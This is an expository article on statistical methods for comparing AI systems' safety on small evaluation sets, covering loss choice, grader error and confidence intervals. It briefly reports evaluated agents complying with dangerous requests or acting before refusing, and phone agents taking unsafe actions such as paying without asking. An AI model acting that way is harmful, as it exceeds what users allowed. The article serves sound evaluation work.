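# Comparing the safety and accuracy of AI systems when test sets are small and results depend on context

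## What it means to say that one AI system is safer than another

In a comparative evaluation, evaluators give two AI systems the same test cases, score each response, and conclude from the scores which system is safer or more accurate. Developers use the results to decide whether a new model is ready for release and which safeguards it needs. The test sets are often small. HumanEval, a well-known programming test, has 164 problems, and an evaluation in which a model works through long tasks with tools may have fewer, because somebody has to build, run and grade every case. With so few cases, the worse system can score higher by luck. The ranking may also change with conditions. For example, one system may do better in English and the other in Hindi. Economists who compare forecasts have worked on both problems since the 1990s, and much of what they found applies to AI.

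A typical conclusion from such an evaluation is that a new model is "safer than its predecessor". Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says plainly in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that it uses the phrase to mean the model scored better on a set of evaluations that someone built. Most people who hear the claim will take it more broadly, as a prediction about what happens when the public uses the model. Getting from the scores to that prediction requires filling in several things that the phrase leaves out.

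### What the claim leaves open

To claim that one AI system is safer than another, an evaluator has to specify both systems, and a model's name is not enough. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI asks evaluators to report the model together with its reasoning setting, tools, safeguards, budget and harness, meaning the surrounding software that lets a model act over many steps. These choices can change results substantially. OpenAI cites a UK AI Security Institute test of hacking ability in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%. A *system* is therefore an AI model as the evaluators ran it, with its prompt, tools, settings and safeguards.

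OpenAI recommends comparing systems with the same tasks, scoring and budget, and with a shared harness or a standard set of harnesses. This is sound advice for comparing capabilities, but it applies only partly to safety. Anthropic takes a safety evaluation to measure a model's propensity to cause harm, and OpenAI expressly leaves open how to evaluate a model's propensity to misbehave. Even a well-controlled comparison covers only the settings in which it was run. In its August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports running its safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning settings, because these account for most use, and its capability evaluations at maximum effort. Both choices are reasonable, but the safety results are for a different system from the one a customer runs at maximum effort.

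The claim also doesn't specify which situations it covers. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two quantities that people often report as one. Benchmark accuracy is how well a system does on the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider set of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is harder to estimate because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A test can therefore establish that one system is safer on a set of 200 prompts without establishing that it is safer on similar prompts.

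Prompts like those in the test may still differ from what the listener cares about. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) treats safety evaluations as laboratory experiments, whose results hold under specific conditions. It gives the example of a model that can spot errors that evaluators have planted in published biology protocols. This is not direct evidence that the model can help someone troubleshoot a failed experiment, although the two abilities may overlap. More test items of the same kind would not provide that evidence, because statistics can only support conclusions about the population the items represent.

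The choice of loss, meaning how an evaluation scores bad outputs, can decide which system ranks as safer. Anthropic wants safety evaluations to account for both how likely a response makes harm and how severe that harm would be. Many scores are cruder. OpenAI describes the main metric in one set of safety tests for GPT-5.4 Thinking as whether the output avoids what OpenAI's policy disallows. This metric counts minor and serious breaches the same, and a developer with a different policy would count different outputs as failures.

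"Safer" can mean safer on average or safer in every context. A *context* is a condition known before the systems respond, such as the language, the turn number or whether there is a deadline. One system can be safer than another on average but much more dangerous in one context. Whether that is acceptable depends on the contexts in which people will use it.

### The statistical terms

An *item* is a single question, and an *episode* is a whole conversation or agent run. The *loss* measures how badly a system did on an item or episode. In the simplest case it is 1 for an unsafe act and 0 otherwise, so a system that fails 60 of 1,000 items has a mean loss of 0.06. The *loss difference* is system A's loss minus system B's loss on the same item, so negative values favour A. With 0-or-1 losses, it is 0 when both systems fail or neither does, and +1 or −1 on a *discordant pair*, an item on which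 exactly one of them fails. Suppose both systems fail 30 of the 1,000 items, only A fails another 30, and only B fails another 50. The mean loss difference is (30 − 50)/1,000 = −0.02, so A fails two percentage points less often.

Another 1,000 items of the same kind would have given a somewhat different figure, and the *standard error* measures how much the figure typically varies from one such set to another. For independent items, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, computes it as the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences divided by the square root of the number of items. In the example that is 0.28/√1,000, or about 0.9 percentage points. Because of the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

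A 95% *confidence interval* runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it, here from −3.7 to −0.3 points. The 95% describes the procedure. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that if one computed such intervals repeatedly and every assumption held, 95% of them would contain the true difference. It is a mistake to say that this particular interval has a 95% chance of containing it.

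The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as far from the tested hypothesis as the one observed, if that hypothesis and all the other assumptions were true. The observed gap is 2.24 standard errors from zero, so the p-value for the hypothesis of no difference is about 0.025. This does not mean that there is a 2.5% chance that the systems are equally safe. Greenland and colleagues also stress that a small p-value does not identify which assumption failed. The systems may differ, or the developer may have run ten evaluations and published the one that came out well. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, reports that even people with advanced training commonly misread these quantities.

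A test reports a difference when the p-value falls below a cut-off, usually 0.05, which the evaluator should fix before seeing the data. The *false-alarm rate* (statisticians call it the size of the test) is how often the test reports a difference when there is none. At a cut-off of 0.05, about 10 of every 200 comparisons between equally safe systems should end in a false alarm. *Power* is how often the test reports a difference of a given size when that difference exists. If the true gap in the example were two points, a test on 1,000 items would have a power of about 61%, so it would miss the difference roughly four times in ten.

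Both rates depend on the standard error being right. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. Using a standard error half the correct size raises the false-alarm rate from the intended 5% to about 33%.

### From forecasts to AI systems

Suppose one forecaster predicts inflation of 2% for a given month, another predicts 2.5%, and the actual figure is 3%. Their errors are 1 and 0.5 percentage points. If the loss is the square of the error, their losses are 1 and 0.25, and the loss difference is 0.75 in favour of the second. One month is weak evidence, so economists examine the mean loss difference over many months. The survey *Forecasting* (2020) attributes much of the growth in formal tests of this kind to a 1995 paper by the economists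 Diebold and Mariano. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (Coroneo and Iacone, 2024) explains that the Diebold–Mariano test takes the forecast errors as given and tests whether the expected loss difference is zero. The test does not require knowing how the forecasts were made, so economists can apply it to survey answers as well as to a model's output.

The method is easy to apply to AI systems because an evaluator can score what each one does without seeing inside it.

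| Comparing forecasts | Comparing AI systems |
|---|---|
| Forecast | System's response or run |
| Forecast error, turned into a loss | Loss, from a grader or a rule |
| Date of the forecast | Item, or turn in a conversation |
| Economic regime, such as a recession | Context, such as a deadline |

The last row matters because two forecasters may do equally well over twenty years while one of them is better in every recession and worse in every boom. If *d* is the difference between their losses and E denotes expected value, *equal average performance* means that E(*d*) = 0 over all items together. *Equal conditional performance* is stricter and means that E(*d* | context) = 0 in every context. Economists test the stricter hypothesis with a method that Giacomini and White published in 2006. *Neural basis expansion analysis with exogenous variables* (2021) applies it to forecasts of electricity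 prices, where the context is the information available when the forecaster had to commit. For AI systems, the context is whatever the evaluator knows about an item before either system responds.

### Where the match fails

People choose the items in an AI evaluation, often with a purpose, whereas the months in a forecaster's record come from history. OpenAI built the safety tests for GPT-5.4 Thinking around cases that its existing models were not yet handling ideally, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Hard cases are useful because a test that every model passes cannot distinguish between them. But a test set built this way over-represents the older models' weak points, so a successor that was no safer overall but had different weak points would tend to look better on it. Miller avoids the selection problem by assuming that the questions are a random draw from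 a large unseen population. The formulas rely on this assumption but cannot establish whether it is true of a given test set, which depends on how the set was assembled.

Many test sets also have no time order. The questions in a multiple-choice exam can be shuffled without losing anything of substance, whereas shuffling the months of an economic record destroys information about how each month resembles the one before. Methods that rely on order therefore suit the turns of a conversation or the steps of an agent's run better than a set of separate questions. Separate questions may still depend on one another in groups, as when several concern the same passage of text, but that dependence doesn't follow a sequence.

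Evaluators of AI systems have an advantage over people who judge forecasters, because they can repeat a test. Nobody can rerun the events of 2008 to see whether a forecaster was unlucky, but an evaluator can give an AI system the same item twice. The answers often differ, because most systems choose their words partly at random. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing evaluations, warns that one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. To account for this randomness, Miller splits each score into the system's average on that question and a random deviation from it. Running every question *K* times divides the variance of the random part by *K* but does not reduce the variation between questions, so running 12 items ten times each is no substitute for running 120 items.

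Reruns help more on some tests than on others. NIST gives the example of two reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged roughly 83% on each. The models answered each word problem about small tables fairly consistently, and more of the variation came from differences between questions. They were less consistent on the same question when judging whether logical statements were valid, so reruns would remove more of the noise from that task, despite the similar average scores.

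### An invented comparison of two agents

Suppose two AI agents, A and B, carry out office tasks with access to files and email. The agents and their results are invented. Each agent runs once through the same 120 episodes, and its loss in each episode is 1 if it commits an unsafe act and 0 otherwise. In 60 routine episodes the instructions mention no deadline, and in the other 60 they put the agent under time pressure. The evaluator knows which kind an episode is before either agent starts, so time pressure is a context in the sense above.

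| Episodes | Both fail | Only A fails | Only B fails | Neither fails | Total | A's failures | B's failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 1 | 1 | 8 | 50 | 60 | 2 | 9 |
| Time-pressured | 2 | 8 | 1 | 49 | 60 | 10 | 3 |
| All | 3 | 9 | 9 | 99 | 120 | 12 | 12 |

Each agent fails 12 times in 120, a rate of 10%, so the mean loss difference is zero. But the difference is −7/60, or about −0.12, in the routine episodes, where A does better, and +7/60 in the time-pressured ones, where B does better. The agents' outcomes differ in only 18 episodes (the discordant pairs), nine in each context.

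The tie also depends on the evaluator having used as many routine episodes as time-pressured ones. Suppose the failure rates in the table were the true ones, though there are too few failures to be sure of that. In an office where nine tasks in ten were routine, A would fail 4.7% of the time and B 14%. In an office where nine in ten were time-pressured, A would fail 15.3% of the time and B 6%.

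## How the choice of loss decides which system looks better

Agents A and B tie at 12 failures each only because the loss gives every unsafe act the same weight. Suppose an unsafe act under a deadline is twice as bad as a routine one, perhaps because nobody has time to undo it. A's total loss is then 2 + (2 × 10) = 22 and B's is 9 + (2 × 3) = 15, so B looks safer. If an unsafe act under a deadline is half as bad as a routine one, the same behavior gives totals of 7 for A and 10.5 for B, so A looks safer.

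The choice of loss matters even more when one system fails often but mildly. Suppose system C has ten failures of severity 1 and system D has two failures of severity 10 on the same items. C does worse if the evaluator counts failures (10 to 2), but D does worse if the evaluator weights them by severity (20 to 10). The ranking depends on whether the evaluator judges a severe failure to be more or less than five times as bad as a mild one.

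Statistical tests cannot settle which system is better on their own, because they compare expected losses and the evaluator has to choose the loss first. With enough data, one loss can give a tiny p-value in favour of C and another a tiny p-value in favour of D, and both results would be correct. The choice of loss stops mattering only when, for every level of severity, one system has no more failures at or above that level than the other. Its total loss is then no higher under any weights that rise with severity.

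### What forecasters found

The standard way to narrow the choice in forecasting is to use only losses that are *consistent* for the mean, which means that a forecaster minimises the expected loss by reporting the mean. Squared error is consistent for the mean, but so are infinitely many other losses, some of which penalise predictions that are too high more than predictions that are too low. These losses can rank the same forecasters differently, so an evaluator still has to choose among them.

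Patton (2020), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, proves that losses with the same optimal forecast rank two forecasters the same way under three conditions: one forecaster knows everything the other knows, both use correct models, and neither model contains estimation error. If any of these fails, the ranking may depend on the loss. In one example, two forecasters predict a variable that depends on two independent signals. One forecaster sees a signal that moves the variable up or down by 1, with equal probability. The other sees a warning of crises, which happen 5% of the time and lower the variable by 5. Both make the best possible use of what they know. The crisis forecaster does better under losses that give more weight to errors at low values, and the other forecaster does better when enough of the weight shifts to high values.

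Patton also finds that the choice of loss changes the ranking of real inflation forecasts. Under squared error, the US Federal Reserve staff predicted inflation better than the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which beat the Michigan survey of consumers. The order changes under losses that punish errors in one direction more heavily. The theoretical reversals concern expected losses, so a longer record would not remove them. Two AI models trained on different data already break the first condition, and there is little reason to expect them to meet the other two.

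Patton concludes that whoever commissions a forecast should name in advance the single loss used to judge it. In an AI evaluation, this also stops a developer from trying several losses and publishing the most flattering one. But some evaluators serve people for whom the same error has very different consequences. A national weather centre cannot name one loss that suits farmers, airlines and wind-farm operators, and the publisher of a public AI ranking has much the same problem.

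### Reading a Murphy diagram

*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) proposes comparing forecasters under the whole family of consistent losses. It proves that every loss in the family is a weighted average of simple losses, one for each threshold θ. When the forecast is the probability of an event, θ describes a user who acts if the stated probability is above θ. This user's loss is θ for a false alarm, 1 − θ for a missed event, and zero for a right decision. At θ = 0.1, the loss from a miss is nine times the loss from a false alarm. A *Murphy diagram* plots each forecaster's average loss against θ, and the lower curve is better.

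Suppose two filters, X and Y, estimate the probability that a request is harmful. Both are tested on the same ten requests, two of which are harmful.

| Filter | Probabilities for the 2 harmful requests | Probabilities for the 8 harmless requests | Average loss at θ = 0.1 | Average loss at θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.4 for four, 0.05 for four | 0.04 | 0 |
| Y | 0.6 and 0.2 | 0.05 for all eight | 0 | 0.05 |

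A user with θ = 0.1 who relies on X blocks both harmful requests and four harmless ones, with a loss of 0.1 for each harmless request blocked. With Y, the same user makes no mistakes. A user with θ = 0.5 makes no mistakes with X, but with Y lets through the harmful request that Y rated at 0.2. The two curves therefore cross, and each filter is better for some users. A single score does not show this. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, equals twice the area under the curve. It is 0.097 for X and 0.082 for Y, so a user with θ = 0.5 who chose by Brier score would pick the wrong filter.

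One forecaster *dominates* another if its curve is at or below the other's at every θ. It then does at least as well under every consistent loss, so evaluators don't need to agree on which loss to use. In a given data set, an evaluator can establish dominance by checking a finite list of thresholds, because the curves jump only at probabilities that the forecasters stated. Dominance can be rare. Among ten artificial forecasters who each gave probabilities for 21 events, Ehm and colleagues found it in only three of the 45 pairs.

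Dominance and crossing can both arise by chance, so Ehm and colleagues add 95% confidence bands to the difference between the curves, using the Diebold–Mariano method. Over 186 quarters, the Survey of Professional Forecasters predicted US recessions better than a model based on interest rates at every θ, but the bands excluded zero only for small θ. For inflation, over 129 quarters, the curves of the professional and consumer surveys crossed, but the bands included zero everywhere, so the crossing may be noise. Each band is valid for one θ at a time, so scanning the whole diagram for a gap produces false alarms more than 5% of the time. *Comparing Predictive Accuracy in the Presence of a Loss Function Shape Parameter* (Barendse and Patton, 2021) presents tests that cover a whole family of losses. In simulations, these tests had good false-alarm rates and power, while existing methods became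 unreliable as the number of losses grew.

An evaluator can plot the mean loss difference between agents A and B against the weight *w* of an unsafe act under a deadline. The difference is (7*w* − 7)/120, a straight line that crosses zero at *w* = 1. Readers can then read off the difference at the weight they would choose. The plot is not strictly a Murphy diagram, because A and B state no probabilities.

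### Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones

A chatbot that refuses every request is useless, but it achieves the lowest possible loss if the loss counts only compliance with harmful requests. *XSTest*, a set of 450 prompts by Röttger and colleagues, measures over-refusal as well as unsafe compliance by pairing harmless prompts that sound dangerous with similar prompts that are unsafe.

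That gives two error rates, and a ranking needs one number. The Safety Index that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched in December 2026 combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless requests that it answers. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes the index as a mean that gives more weight to refusing harmful requests, because it covers harms that nearly everyone condemns. The weight can decide the ranking. Suppose a cautious model refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while a permissive model refuses 92% and answers 95%. With equal weights, the permissive model scores higher, 93.5 to 84.5. If refusals have 90% of the weight, the cautious model scores higher, 96.1 to 92.3. The order changes when refusals have about 78% of the weight. A hospital and a children's homework service could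 reasonably choose weights on different sides of that figure, so both rates should appear next to the combined score.

With agents, the evaluator must also decide when a refusal counts. In December 2026 the evaluation company Arena published a safety ranking of 15 open-weight models. It gave each model 735 dangerous requests, five times each, in a sandbox without network access. According to 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, the models complied in about 15% of runs on average, but in 29.5% of cases a model refused only after taking some action. These cases count as successes under a loss based on the final answer but may not under one based on actions.

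The scoring of repeated attempts also matters. If a request counts as a failure when the model complies at least once in five attempts, the average failure rate rises from 15% to 28.8%, and the rate for the most compliant model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, rises from 44.2% to 68.3%. If that model were equally likely to comply with every request, its rate would rise to about 95%, so its failures must cluster on particular requests. Two models with the same failure rate per run can therefore differ a great deal in how many requests they would eventually comply with if a user kept trying.

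### Safe or unable to act

An agent can also avoid harm through incompetence. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, tested eight phone-operating agents at 700 risky moments from real phone use, such as a screen that demands payment before a download. Each agent had to choose the next action. The researchers sorted the choices into safe actions (for example, asking the user before paying), unsafe actions, and actions that did nothing useful, such as tapping an irrelevant part of the screen. They then computed

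conditional safety = safe actions / (safe actions + unsafe actions).

Some rankings reverse depending on the measure. On the 684 moments in the main analysis, AutoGLM 9B looks slightly safer than Gemini 3.1 Pro by its rate of unsafe actions, 9.5% against 10.4%. But AutoGLM did nothing useful 71.5% of the time and took the safe action 19.0% of the time, against 62.0% for Gemini. Its conditional safety, the share of safe actions among safe and unsafe ones, was therefore 66.7%, compared with Gemini's 85.7%. When Tang and colleagues removed the screenshots from 200 of the moments, the average rate of unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1% because the agents could no longer see what they were doing.

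Across the eight agents, general skill at using a phone correlated at 0.906 with the rate of producing any relevant action, but at only 0.239 with conditional safety. Tang and colleagues conclude that ordinary task success cannot substitute for a safety test. MobileAgent 3.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 support this conclusion, since they had nearly the same general score but conditional safety of 31.4% and 88.0%. The weak correlation is less convincing evidence, because with eight agents its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.56 to 0.81, so the true relationship could be strong.

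Conditional safety is also flawed because it compares agents on different moments. AutoGLM's score is based on about 195 moments and Gemini's on about 495, and the moments at which a weak agent manages to act are probably easier. Doing nothing useful is also not always a sign of inability. Loosening the prompt's rules about asking for permission raised Claude's rate of useful actions from 38.0% to 51.5%.

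The right measure depends on the decision. The rate of unsafe actions, which is low for AutoGLM, is the better measure of how much harm it would do today. That rate is nearly useless for predicting what will happen once AutoGLM's successor can read the screen properly, and conditional safety is a better guide. Publishing the rates of all three outcomes lets readers assess both.

### When the grader makes mistakes

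Even a well-chosen loss depends on somebody noticing the failures. In large evaluations the grader is often another AI model, which researchers call a judge. Its *sensitivity* is the share of truly unsafe responses that it flags, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of safe responses that it flags by mistake. Together they determine what the evaluator sees:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate).

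Suppose system E gives unsafe responses 2% of the time and system F 4%. The judge has a sensitivity of 90% for both, but a false-positive rate of 5% for E and 2% for F, perhaps because E tends to repeat the harmful request while refusing it. The observed rates are (0.9 × 2%) + (0.05 × 98%) = 6.7% for E and (0.9 × 4%) + (0.02 × 96%) = 5.5% for F. E looks worse even though it is unsafe half as often as F, and nearly three-quarters of the responses flagged for E are false positives.

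If the judge makes errors at the same rates for both systems, and its sensitivity exceeds its false-positive rate, the errors don't change which system looks better. The observed gap is the true gap multiplied by the difference between sensitivity and the false-positive rate, so it is smaller but in the same direction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* relies on this assumption of equal error rates when it compares one model before and after retraining. The assumption is more plausible there than for models from two developers, whose styles may differ in ways that affect the judge.

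Adding more judges may not help. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested 14 AI judges, including the now dated GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 3. The judges unanimously recognised about 58% of the valid outputs, but only 2% of the invalid ones. All 14 missed the same 26% of invalid outputs, so no vote among them could have caught those. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists evaluator model errors as a source of substantial uncertainty in its safety grades.

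The remedy is to have people label a random subsample of each system's responses, including responses that the judge passed, since checking only the flagged ones reveals nothing about misses. The subsample gives estimates of the judge's two rates, and turning the formula around gives

corrected rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

This is (6.7% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 2% for E and (5.52% − 2%) / (90% − 2%) = 4% for F, which restores the right order.

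The correction costs precision, because the judge's error rates are themselves estimates. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, work out the cost for a test of whether one system's failure rate is below a fixed tolerance. Their variance has three parts, and carried over to the corrected rate it becomes

variance = [*q*(1 − *q*)/*N* + *p*²*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*₁ + (1 − *p*)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*n*₀] / (*s* − *f*)².

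Here *p* is the true rate, *q* the observed rate, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-positive rate. The judge labels *N* responses, and people label a subsample, finding *n*₁ unsafe and *n*₀ safe responses. Only the first part shrinks when the judge labels more responses.

Suppose the judge labels 10,000 of E's responses and people label 500, of which about ten turn out to be unsafe. The corrected rate of 2% then has a standard error of 1.2 percentage points. The 500 human labels alone would give a standard error of 0.6 points, so using the judge makes the estimate worse. When failures are rare, a judge is useful only if it almost never flags a safe response. With a false-positive rate of 0.2% instead of 5%, the standard error would be 0.3 points, half the error from human labels alone.

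Feng and colleagues derive the general condition under which using a judge with human labels gives more statistical power than using human labels alone. They also find that every practical method performs much worse than an ideal one given the judge's exact error rates. One alternative, prediction-powered inference, uses the judge's labels to reduce the variance of the human-based estimate without modelling the judge's errors separately. It had more power in their experiments, but an evaluator learns less from it about what is wrong with the judge. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses constrained maximum likelihood to combine human and judge labels.

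The estimated difference between two systems includes the uncertainty from both corrections. With 500 human labels for each system, the corrected gap between E and F is two points with a standard error of 1.4 points, so the estimate is too imprecise to show which system is safer.

In the office example, each agent failed 12 times, but the same judge would make B look better than A if its false-positive rate were 5% for A and 2% for B. It would flag about 16 of A's episodes and 13 of B's. There are only 240 runs to grade, so people can read them all, though they will still disagree on some. Two experts who labelled the phone agents' actions for Tang and colleagues agreed on 86.1% of a sample of 158.

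## Estimating a difference from a small evaluation set

Even with perfect grading, chance affects a count such as the 12 failures in 120 episodes of agents A and B. An evaluator therefore needs an interval around each failure rate and around the difference between them. The usual interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, tends to be too narrow when items are few or failures are rare. The alternatives below all assume the items are independent draws from a larger population. If items come in related groups, the evaluator needs clustered standard errors, which a later section covers.

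### Why the usual interval fails

With *k* failures in *n* items, the observed rate is *r* = *k*/*n* and its standard error is √[*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*]. For agent A, the standard error is 2.7 percentage points, so the usual 95% interval runs from 4.6% to 15.4%.

The formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent values follows a bell curve from sample to sample. With few failures, the curve is lopsided. The formula also uses the observed failure rate in place of the true one, which causes the worst errors near zero. If an agent fails none of its items, its observed rate and standard error are both 0, so the interval has no width and implies certainty that the agent never fails. Agent A failed 2 of the 60 routine episodes, which gives a usual interval of −1.2% to 7.9%, although a failure rate cannot be negative.

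*Coverage* is the share of intervals that contain the true value across many repeats of the whole evaluation. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage. If a system's true failure rate is 1%, a set of 100 items will contain no failures 37% of the time. In those cases the interval shrinks to a point at zero and misses the true rate, so coverage cannot be higher than 63%. At a true failure rate of 2%, coverage is about 87%.

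Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured coverage by simulation. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 artificial data sets of each size (3, 10, 30 and 100 items) and checked how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. At 100 items, the usual 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time, and smaller sets did worse. An evaluator who uses such an interval as a test would raise a false alarm 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. These figures are averages that include many systems with success rates near 50%, for which the usual interval works well. The shortfall is larger at failure rates of a few per cent, which are common in safety evaluations.

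The bootstrap, a popular alternative, has the same problem. It draws many new sets of *n* items from the original ones, with repeats allowed, computes the failure rate in each, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. If the original set contains no failures, neither does any new set, so this interval also has zero width. Bowyer and colleagues used 10,000 resamples for each interval and still found coverage well below the stated level in small data sets. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reaches the same conclusion from newer simulations of evaluations with fewer than 100 items. The smooth bootstrap was the only variant that kept its stated coverage on graded scores, but its intervals became wider than necessary as the number of items grew.

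### Better intervals for one failure rate

The *Wilson interval* replaces the single standard error with a different one for each candidate value of the true rate. It keeps every candidate that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors from the observed rate. Take 16% as a candidate for agent A. If the true rate were 16%, the standard error would be 3.3 points, and the observed 10% would be only 1.8 standard errors away, so 16% stays in. The usual interval leaves it out. A true rate of 5% would imply a standard error of 2.0 points, which puts the observed rate 2.5 standard errors away, so 5% drops out although the usual interval includes it. Solving for the two end points gives

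[*r* + *z*²/(2*n*)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*) ± [*z* / (1 + *z*²/*n*)] × √[*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²)],

with *z* = 1.96. For 12 failures in 120 this is 11.2% ± 5.4 points, or 5.8% to 16.7%.

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what the evaluator believes about the failure rate before seeing data. If every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible beforehand, the distribution afterwards is

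Beta(1 + *k*, 1 + *n* − *k*).

For agent A, the posterior distribution is Beta(13, 109), and its middle 95% also runs from 5.8% to 16.7%. Given the prior, the evaluator can say that the true rate has a 95% probability of lying in this Bayesian interval, but cannot say the same of the confidence interval, even though the endpoints match.

The *exact*, or Clopper–Pearson, interval is calculated directly from binomial probabilities, without a bell-curve approximation. It contains every rate that an exact test with 2.5% in each tail would not reject.

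| Method | 12 failures in 120 | 2 failures in 60 | 0 failures in 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 4.6% to 15.4% | −1.2% to 7.9% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 5.8% to 16.7% | 0.9% to 11.4% | 0% to 6.0% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 5.8% to 16.7% | 1.0% to 11.3% | 0.04% to 5.9% |
| Exact | 5.3% to 16.8% | 0.4% to 11.5% | 0% to 6.0% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or the Bayesian interval and consider the exact interval too wide. Arawjo also recommends the Wilson interval for a single failure rate. Researchers who test agents have begun to use it because their data sets are small. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) applies it to groups of tasks where many observed rates are close to zero, and *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) proposes it for repeated runs of a single task, even when there are only three runs.

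The Wilson interval has good coverage on average over possible true rates, but it does worse at some very low ones. If the true failure rate is just under 0.15% and there are 120 items, a single failure is enough to put the whole interval above the true rate. At least one failure occurs about 16% of the time, so coverage is only 84%. These errors make the system look more dangerous than it is, which a regulator may not mind. The exact interval always covers the true rate at least 95% of the time, and that guarantee is worth some extra width if a release decision depends on it.

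The Bayesian interval depends on the prior. Under a uniform prior, a failure rate above 50% is as likely as one below it, which few people would believe of a widely used chatbot. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated systems that did not match the uniform prior, the Bayesian intervals were too wide, but the problem faded fairly quickly as the number of items grew. A narrower prior would give narrower intervals, but people would argue about who chose it.

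### When no failures occur

A developer who sees no failures usually wants to know how high the true rate could still be. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of no failures in *n* independent items is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%. For 60 items,

(1 − *p*)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%.

An agent that fails nearly one time in twenty would therefore complete 60 episodes without a failure 5% of the time. The bound is lower than the 6.0% in the table because it is one-sided. The lower end can only be zero, so the whole 5% risk of error is placed on the upper end.

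If a system has no failures on *n* items, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its failure rate is approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 items without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 2,995. A single failure raises the bound, so a developer who expects a true rate of 0.1% would need considerably more items.

### Comparing two systems on the same items

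Separate intervals for A and B are a poor way to compare them, because they ignore the fact that both agents faced the same episodes. Some episodes are harder than others for any agent, and the difficulty cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one loss from the other. In symbols,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

where the covariance is positive if the systems tend to fail on the same items. For the two agents, each variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Both failed in 3 of the 120 episodes, a rate of 0.025, whereas unrelated agents with these failure rates would both fail in 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of them. The covariance is the difference, 0.015, and the variance of A − B is 0.18 − 0.03 = 0.15. Pairing brings the standard error of the difference down from 3.9 to 3.5 points. The gain is small because the agents mostly fail in different episodes.

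The usual 95% interval for the difference is therefore 0 ± 6.9 points. It has the same weakness as the interval for one rate, since its width is zero when two systems agree on every item. Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval, which adds one to each of the two discordant counts and two to the number of items before applying the usual formula. It gives ±7.2 points for agents A and B. If they had agreed in all 120 episodes, it would still give ±2.3 points.

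Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method for paired data instead. It simulates 10,000 possible pairs of systems, each with two success rates and a correlation, and gives more weight to the pairs that would have made the observed results likely. In their simulations it performed better than the usual interval and the bootstrap, but they did not compare it with Bonett–Price. Arawjo did, and found that Bonett–Price had better worst-case coverage, controlled false alarms better and ran much faster. Arawjo also found that the Bayesian method got worse beyond about 125 items. A likely reason is that more data rule out more of the simulated pairs, leaving nearly all the weight on a few.

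To test whether the two failure rates differ, an evaluator can use *McNemar's test*. Only the discordant pairs matter, because the other items favour neither system. If the systems have the same failure rate, each discordant pair is equally likely to go against A or against B, like the toss of a fair coin. The exact test therefore asks how often *D* fair tosses would split at least as unevenly as the *D* discordant pairs did:

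*p*-value = 2 × P(*X* ≤ the smaller count), with *X* ~ Binomial(*D*, ½), and never more than 1.

Agents A and B have 18 discordant pairs, nine against each, and this even split gives a p-value of 1. The agents could still differ in safety, because the interval above includes differences from A being seven points safer than B to A being seven points less safe. With a prior that favors neither agent, the posterior probability that A is safer is 50%.

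For the invented systems in the first section, with 30 and 50 discordant failures in 1,000 items, the usual test gave a p-value of 0.025, while the exact test gives 0.033. The exact test is cautious because the number of heads in a series of coin tosses must be a whole number, so its false-alarm rate is usually below 5%. Arawjo recommends the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the split that occurred. It gives 0.026 here but, unlike the exact test, does not guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

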